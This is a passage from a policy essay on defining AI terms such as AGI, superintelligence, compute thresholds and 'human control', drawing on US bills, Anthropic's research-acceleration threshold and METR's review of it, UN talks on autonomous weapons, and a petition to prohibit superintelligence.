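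Section 1533 of the same act has a precise definition but a worse gap. It requires the Pentagon to assess its "major" AI systems, defined as those already in operational use with at least 500 users a year in the department. Officials can easily count users, but Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might be available to only a few people or still be in development.

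### A bill with two kinds of definition

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, defines one class of system by compute and another by ability. An "advanced artificial intelligence system" is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its developer would have to take part in a federal testing programme and hand over the system's code, data and other materials on request. A developer that released a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

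"Artificial superintelligence" means AI that has, or can easily be modified to have, all three of these characteristics: it can work "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time" toward broad objectives; it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks"; and it may be able to change itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

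The second characteristic is close to what Dragan and colleagues at Google DeepMind call AGI. Hassabis would not accept it as a description of superintelligence, a word he reserves for things no human brain could do. The terms "long stretches", "most" and "plausibly" leave even more room for disagreement.

The bill's definition of superintelligence guides its testing programme and carries no fine. Officials would assess whether systems could reach superintelligence and prepare options, including nationalisation, in case it "seems likely to arise". The fine depends on a number instead, which is sensible as long as nobody later attaches penalties to the definition.

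Another broad definition is that of a "loss-of-control scenario", which includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". A chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200 fits that wording. The programme would collect data on such incidents, so an official who applied the definition literally could report large numbers of minor errors as losses of control.

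Supporters' main criticism is that the bill does not require disclosure early enough. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction, praised the bill but regretted that developers would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally. The bill counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to start training, so officials might be able to ask for information at that stage, but they could not count on receiving it without asking.

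### The proposals before Congress in December 2026

The newer federal proposals would give officials more power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with authority to evaluate advanced AI and block dangerous models.

As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act varied its requirements by developer size and aimed at the largest developers and most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It developed part of an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which set the threshold for large frontier developers at $500 million in annual revenue, as ArcaMax reported. That matches California's figure. Revenue is even easier to check than compute, but it is a weak indicator of danger, since a well-funded start-up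 could train a powerful model before selling anything.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The definition of "advanced" would matter more than in a law that only requires reports, because a company with a model slightly smaller than those covered might be able to sell it without permission. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

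The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Neither revenue nor the size of a single training run measures that growth, so officials would have to decide which capabilities to measure, how to measure them and over what period. Anthropic has been trying to answer much the same questions in its safety policy since 2024.

### Who can change the number

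Lawmakers know that their thresholds will age, but they have given different people the power to correct them.

| Text | Test | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | More than 10^23 FLOP, plus language, image or video output | The Commission |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | The California legislature, after yearly advice from a state department |
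| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | More than 10^26 operations | The Secretary of Energy, if Congress passes a joint resolution |
| Section 1535 | None for AGI | The committee can choose its own meaning |

As written, the EU's arrangement is the quickest to update. Under a recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, officials should adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplement it with benchmarks. But the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still had the original threshold of 10^25.

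In its first annual review, due by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify it. Those are good reasons to keep a threshold based on the number of operations used in training. But the department must also recommend a definition that keeps up with the most advanced models, and it may find that no single number meets all these requirements well.

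The Hawley–Blumenthal procedure would protect developers from a regulator who keeps lowering the threshold. It would also leave an outdated threshold in force whenever Congress was too divided or too busy to pass a resolution.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Company safety policies follow Schuett's advice more closely because they name abilities. OpenAI's "critical" level for cybersecurity is one example. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a similar threshold for models that could help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction.

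Anthropic's threshold for AI research is harder to write because the danger lies in the speed of progress rather than in one harmful act. If AI makes AI research much faster, new dangers could appear before anyone has prepared for them. Under the October 2024 version of the policy, a model would reach the threshold if it could either "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" or cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling is growth in training compute, adjusted for better algorithms.

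Anthropic also defined "dramatic". The second test would be met if people observed or projected two years' worth of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, within one year. Anthropic estimated that pace at 35-fold growth a year, so two years of progress would be 35², or roughly 1,000-fold.

In March 2025 Anthropic split the two tests into separate thresholds, which made sense because a model could meet one without meeting the other. It might speed up senior researchers enormously without being able to do a junior job by itself, or it might do the junior job at such a high cost that research hardly sped up.

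The first test depended heavily on opinion. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, its evidence included a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Their judgement was useful because they used the model every day. But their employer would face extra duties if they said yes, and each had to decide what an entry-level researcher does.

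Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026. By November, the threshold concerned AI-accelerated progress and still applied whether the speed-up was observed or expected. On 10 November, the company said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It reached this conclusion "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

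### What METR found

Five days earlier, METR had published its own assessment, for which Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that recent progress on well-specified tasks had been twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI helped with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

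METR's observation that progress was "twice as fast" is compatible with Anthropic's statement that it only expected "two years of progress in one", because the two claims use different measures. METR compared recent progress with that of 2024 and 2025, whereas Anthropic's 2024 policy used the average from 2018 to 2024. METR looked at performance on tasks with clear goals, while the policy referred to effective training compute. The policy also concerned the world's most capable model, whichever company had built it.

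Readers can't investigate much further because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could accelerate other developers. If the evidence shows how to make AI research faster, publishing it could increase the danger the threshold is meant to address. Withholding it also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction each consideration explains.

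California's rule on redactions might not help, since it covers documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law, and an outside evaluator wrote this one. Sarma and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They argue that AI companies are best placed to track how far AI is automating their research, and that outsiders working from indirect signs would be much less reliable. But they expect each company to hesitate to share such figures if its rivals don't share theirs, so they suggest industry agreements or a government-run exchange.

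The written threshold was still quite useful. METR had a definite subject to investigate and could tell readers that an earlier report had understated it. Anthropic had to say whether it had met the threshold and on what basis, in a filing where false statements can bring legal penalties. Outsiders could not check Brockman's remark about AGI at the Astra launch in the same way.

The word "expect" gave Anthropic discretion again. The company chose the forecast, judged whether it was high enough and decided how much of the evidence to make public. Its incentives are also mixed. Meeting the threshold brings more scrutiny, but telling future shareholders that its models will soon speed up its own research can also help its business.

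### The case for discretion

The threshold should keep the word "expected" because a forecast gives earlier warning, even though any forecast requires judgement. A company that waited until it had observed a dramatic acceleration would start preparing after the acceleration had begun. If progress doubled in speed, a safety measure that takes a year to build would be ready after models had made two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate.

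Developers can also avoid a fixed threshold. A developer that stops training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations stays just outside SB 53, an example of Goodhart's law. Developers gain much less from doing this if an official can designate models that fall below the threshold, as the Commission can. In a press release on the FRONTIER Act carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the bill, argued that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work" because the technology changes faster than the law. He prefers independent verifiers accountable for results.

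Case-by-case judgement is also affordable when there are few cases. Frontier models cost so much to train that a detailed review of each one adds little to the total. A reviewer can examine the safeguards, the software around the model and the people who will have access to it, none of which a compute threshold measures. Basumallik and colleagues similarly accept that Congress had some reason to leave performance thresholds out of the defence act, since they might quickly go out of date and then be hard to change.

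They object to discretion without guidance. Section 1533 requires "governance structures" and a risk assessment without specifying what either should include, so Congress will find it hard to tell whether the Pentagon has done a good job. The same problem arises when a company judges whether it has reached its own threshold, because outsiders need to be able to say when that judgement is wrong.

Under the EU's presumption, a developer whose model meets the numerical threshold has to come forward and justify any exception to an official who can refuse it. A safety policy could treat forecasts similarly. A company that declares a threshold met because of expected progress could publish the expected speed-up, the date by which it should happen and the measure it will use, and give the sensitive evidence to a regulator. Competitors would learn little about its methods from a sentence such as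 "by December 2027 we expect our models to improve three times as fast as in 2025", and after that date anyone with access to the results could check it.

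## When a vague term is worth keeping

Laws and safety policies need criteria that somebody can check, but people start arguing about AI long before they are ready to write a law. Campaigners, diplomats and researchers often begin with an undefined term, and there are good arguments for letting them keep it, at least for a while.

### Pointing in a direction

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares progress towards AGI with driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. The passengers may disagree about when they have arrived, because the region has no sharp edge. Their disagreement doesn't show that the Bay Area was never a real place or that they were wrong to head for it. On this view, people should have expected to disagree on arrival about whether a system such as GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

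Irving's comparison illustrates how a word can be meaningful without a clear boundary. Travellers leaving New York have about 40 hours of driving ahead of them, so it hardly matters whether they mean San Francisco or San Jose, which are an hour apart. Toner's picture of AGI as a fuzzy cloud suggests that the term's exact meaning hardly mattered in the early 2000s either.

But the arrival time matters a lot to a passenger who is nearly there and has an appointment in San Jose. The comparison also assumes that the possible destinations are close together. AI's abilities are uneven, so a system may meet one definition of AGI years before another, and governments may have to make their most important decisions in those years.

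People disagree about the details of things that are near, things that are far off and things that will never happen, so disagreement about AGI is poor evidence that it is near. *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it is good evidence. One reader parodied the argument by pointing out that people also disagree about what the second coming will look like, so it "must be upon us". Nearly everyone agrees about the extreme cases, however. A spam filter is not AGI, and a machine that could do every human job and match Einstein's discoveries would be. The word therefore refers to something, even if people can't agree where it begins.

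Toner herself thinks the slang term "AGI-pilled" benefits from being vague. It describes someone who expects AI to become very good very soon and to matter enormously. The term conveys an attitude, so an exact definition of AGI would add nothing.

### Cooperating without agreeing

Vague words can also help people work together. The classic example comes from Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer's 1989 study of Berkeley's Museum of Vertebrate Zoology. The museum's first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence for his theories about how environments shape species. Its patron, Annie Alexander, wanted to record California's wildlife before it disappeared. Amateur collectors loved the outdoors, and trappers could earn something from their catch.

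These people had different aims, but they could all contribute to a collection about California. The amateurs' maps of the state showed trails and campsites, while the biologists filled the same outline with ecological zones. Star and Griesemer called such things "boundary objects", meaning things loose enough for each group to adapt to its own purposes and stable enough for all of them to recognise. The term "AGI" was similarly useful to the rival researchers at Goertzel's early workshops.

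But the museum also needed precision. Grinnell had collectors follow strict instructions and record where and when they caught each animal, because a skin without a date or location was useless to him. Star later complained that people who borrowed the idea remembered its flexibility but neglected the working arrangements that went with it. AGI researchers could similarly disagree about the goal but report their experiments in a common format.

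In 1984 Eric Eisenberg, who studied communication in organisations, argued that managers often do well to be unclear on purpose, which he called strategic ambiguity. University staff, for example, can rally around "academic freedom" while holding very different ideas of what it protects, a result Eisenberg called "unified diversity". Brockman's description of AGI as a "mission concept" fits this idea, since an engineer who hopes to cure diseases and one who hopes to automate offices can both work towards AGI.

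Eisenberg recognised that ambiguity also lets speakers deny what they seemed to say and helps people in power stay there. "Academic freedom" may unite a university's staff as a slogan, but it's too vague to settle whether to discipline a professor for a particular lecture. Someone has to decide what the term means, and that person usually isn't neutral.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "incompletely theorized agreements" (1995) are agreements between people who support the same policy for different reasons, so they are not another defence of vague words. In one of his examples, people agree to protect endangered species without settling which reason for doing so is right. Some believe they have a duty to nature, others value stable ecosystems, and others hope that a rare plant will yield a medicine.

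Sunstein's supporters of conservation can agree on a quite specific decision while leaving the theory unsettled. Applied to AI, his argument favours replacing "AGI" with a criterion. A legislator who fears an AI takeover and another who fears unemployment can both vote to inspect models trained with more than 10^26 operations without agreeing about AGI. Sunstein also discussed people who agree on an abstraction, such as a constitutional right to free speech, but disagree about particular cases. That works partly because courts have the authority to decide those cases. Courts don't decide what counts as AGI unless a contract or law uses the term.

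### Defining too early

A definition written before anyone understands a technology can be based on the wrong feature. Gubrud's 1997 definition required AGI to rival the human brain in complexity and speed. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues object to definitions that depend on how a machine works instead of what it can do. A law based on Gubrud's wording might have exempted a system that could plan a war but was far less complex than a brain.

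Precise wording also makes it easier for people to stay just outside a rule. In 1995, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN arms treaty, banned lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. They set the threshold for blindness at sight worse than 20/200 in both eyes, meaning the victim sees less at 20 feet than a person with normal sight sees at 200. But the ban allows an army to use a laser to disable an enemy's gunsight, even if it blinds the gunner by accident.

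Still, the laser ban mainly supports being precise early. Countries agreed on it before armies had used such weapons on any scale, and they added a duty to take "all feasible precautions" against blinding people with other lasers. That duty, which lawyers would call a standard, covers much of what the ban misses. Drafters who worry that a precise rule will target the wrong thing can therefore write a narrow rule now and add a broader duty.

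### Defending a stretched word

A researcher who has spent 20 years on general-purpose learning may have no other short name for her subject than "AGI". If people who use the term carefully drop it whenever a company uses it loosely, marketing departments will decide what it means. Companies may be using it loosely because it marks a distinction that people care about.

A replacement term can also become confusing. Toner notes that after ChatGPT, people kept "artificial general intelligence" and added "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and she jokes about how similar the two sound. The EU now regulates "general-purpose AI models", most of which nobody would call AGI.

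Morris would rather define "AGI" than abandon it. She told Scientific American that people appreciated her group's definition because it took a practical, empirical approach to an often controversial subject. But most people never read the definition. *The easiest way to achieve artificial general intelligence* gives the example of a robot that recognises itself in a mirror. If scientists adopted that as a test of sentience, many newspaper readers would think the robot had feelings. A company that announced "competent AGI" under Morris's scheme would cause similar confusion.

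How much trouble a new definition causes depends on the audience. A researcher who redefines "AGI" can keep the term at a conference where everybody has read her paper, and use a plain phrase when she talks to a journalist.

### Thirteen years of "meaningful human control"

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are a test case for all these arguments. CCW members agreed in November 2013 to discuss the subject. Around then Article 36, a British campaign group, began arguing that people must keep "meaningful human control" over attacks. The phrase spread because it was hard to oppose, since a pacifist could read it as saying that machines must never kill, while an army officer could read it as describing existing practice.

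Governments often defined autonomous weapons in ways that suited them. British military doctrine once described an autonomous system as one that understands "higher-level intent and direction", which no weapon of the time could do. In 2018 China listed several features of the weapons it had in mind, including that nobody could stop them once they had started. Few generals want a weapon they can't switch off, so a ban on such weapons would have restricted militaries very little. The United States avoided the word "control" and preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from a 2012 Pentagon directive.

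In 2023, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). "Instrument" could mean a treaty or a voluntary code, so countries could work on the same text whether they wanted a treaty or opposed one.

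The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising that text. The November 2024 version, summarised in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, would have banned the use of weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". That phrase satisfied more governments than "meaningful human control", but it did not specify what each context requires.

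Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that In den Bosch then asked delegates a better question. Must a person always supervise the weapon while it selects and attacks a target, or can they exercise control beforehand? Under the first view, an officer might have to approve each strike, while under the second, the officer could choose an area, a time limit and a type of target, then let the weapon select and attack targets within those limits. Two governments could both support "human control" for years without discovering that they disagreed about this.

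### The definition of September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted a report by consensus. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and attack a target and cause loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

Some of the wording was a compromise over scope. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that when In den Bosch restored the word "identify" early in the year, he added a paragraph to reassure delegates who feared the word would narrow the definition. For example, one could argue that a device set off by anything warm selects a target without identifying it. He also removed a passage that defined "lethal".

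A different compromise made the definition broader. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components. In den Bosch replaced this with "operating together" because delegations might understand the older term differently, and he thought the meaning was the same. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari is less sure. A weather station may send data to a missile battery that could fire without the data, so the station is not functionally integrated with the missiles, but the two arguably operate together. Governments might then have to legally review sensors and software that are not weapons, just because they could feed information to one. Sari doubts that anyone clearly intended this.

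The report's language on control has the same weakness. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, Russia called human control "an important element" but left its "specific forms and methods" to each state. Austria said at the same meeting that humans must always remain in control, and warned against a "myriad of national approaches". Both countries had accepted the report. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said it understood that the words "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control.

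The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows that a more precise rule is possible. It proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person can trigger, and on those whose target profile represents people. An inspector could check a weapon against much of this without deciding whether anybody's control is meaningful. The ICRC also wanted to limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. A tank stays a military object all day, whereas a bus may carry soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon. Earlier drafts contained that limit, but the draft that the ICRC was commenting on did not.

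### "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate"

In November the CCW's members met to decide what to do with the report. At first, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but the CCW works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the wording changed.

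| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed to understand |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
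| Saturday, 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The experts have 2027 and 2028 to write the text. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that countries will not decide whether the text should be binding until it is drafted. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

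Vague wording made this decision possible. Russia would not accept the verb "negotiate", and most other countries would not end the talks, so they needed a verb both sides could accept. The word "instrument" had served the same purpose since 2023. Without such words, there would probably have been no report in September and no drafting mandate in November.

It is harder to show that vagueness caused the 13-year delay. If an unclear definition had been the main obstacle, the September definition should have made a treaty much easier, but the talks broke down over binding rules eleven weeks later. Russia reportedly rejected the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", which were the clearest ones proposed. Russia holds that existing law already covers these weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms. A taboo test would have exposed this disagreement sooner but would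 not have removed it.

Vague wording may also have caused delay by keeping the majority in a process that any opponent could block. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Countries that wanted to ban landmines left the CCW process and signed their own treaty in 1997, and others did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia or the United States would have obvious limits. But each new round of talks about an "instrument" gives the 98 a reason to wait, and armies are already using some of the technology.

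### Trump, Xi and human control

American and Chinese leaders used similar language when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), China's account of the meeting said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", and President Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

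A person can be "involved" in a decision without having it "under control". An officer who approves a hundred computer-chosen targets an hour is involved in every strike, but has 36 seconds for each and may do little more than press a button. "Military decisions" is also very broad, covering fuel orders as well as missile launches. The headline's "SI", for superintelligence, also makes it unclear whether the agreement covers the AI that armies have today.

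Xi and President Biden had agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement is much clearer because it covers one decision and a violation is easy to describe, although outsiders would struggle to detect one.

The 2026 language could still be useful as a starting point. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing incidents (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Officials in that dialogue could list the military decisions that always need a person and say what that person must do. If they have no list after a year or two of meetings, the shared phrase will mainly have made the leaders look as if they agreed.

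### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a short statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

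The petition's signatories had such different politics that they probably would not have signed a 40-page bill. The general word "superintelligence" let them show that concern about it crosses party lines, and the public could understand the demand without knowing technical terms such as "floating-point operation". Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, objected that nobody could turn such a statement into policy. That would be a fair criticism of a bill, but a petition can succeed by persuading legislators to write one.

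The statement describes superintelligence as able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A ban only on systems that had passed that test would come too late, because somebody would already have built one. Legislators would have to prohibit something that inspectors can see earlier, such as training runs above a certain size or AI systems that do most of a company's AI research. Signatories might then disagree about whether the ban covered too much or too little.

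The conditions for lifting the ban also need clearer definitions. "Broad scientific consensus" could mean agreement among 60% of AI researchers or 95%, and it could include or exclude researchers whose employers want to build the system. The campaign can leave these questions open while it collects signatures, but its supporters would be wise to discuss them before a legislature takes up the idea.

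### Questions that decide the matter

Whether a vague term is worth keeping depends mostly on the practical consequences of using it. It helps to ask whether the term binds anyone, whether anyone can declare that its conditions have been met, and whether somebody must define it precisely by a set date.

| Use of the word | Who is bound | Who can declare it met | Date for making it precise |
|---|---|---|---|
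| "AGI" in the 2019 Microsoft–OpenAI contract | Both companies | Apparently OpenAI alone | None |
| "AGI" in the 2026 defence act | A Pentagon committee, which must study it | Nobody needs to | Report due 31 January 2027 |
| "Instrument" on autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | CCW members, by consensus | After drafting in 2027 and 2028 |
| "Human control" in the accounts of the Shenzhen talks | Nobody in writing | Nobody | None |
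| "Superintelligence" in the 2025 statement | Nobody | Nobody | None |

A vague term that binds somebody needs a criterion, or at least a judge whom both sides trust. Diplomats could leave phrases like "human oversight" undefined for years because no army had to change its plans. The phrase became a practical problem as soon as it limited a customer. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, describes how the US Department of War pressed Anthropic in early 2026 to change its terms, which forbade using its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons that operate without human oversight.

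When a contract condition contains a vague term and one party can declare the condition met, the vagueness favours that party, as it did OpenAI under the 2019 contract. Vague terms are safer in campaign slogans in this respect, because nobody gains a legal right by announcing that superintelligence has arrived.

A deadline for defining a vague term matters even when nobody is bound, because people who have built a coalition around a loose word are reluctant to define it and lose members. Missing the deadline also has to have consequences. When the CCW experts finish in 2028, Russia could again refuse to make the text binding. The 98 countries could announce now that they will negotiate their own treaty if the CCW has not adopted a binding protocol by the end of that year.
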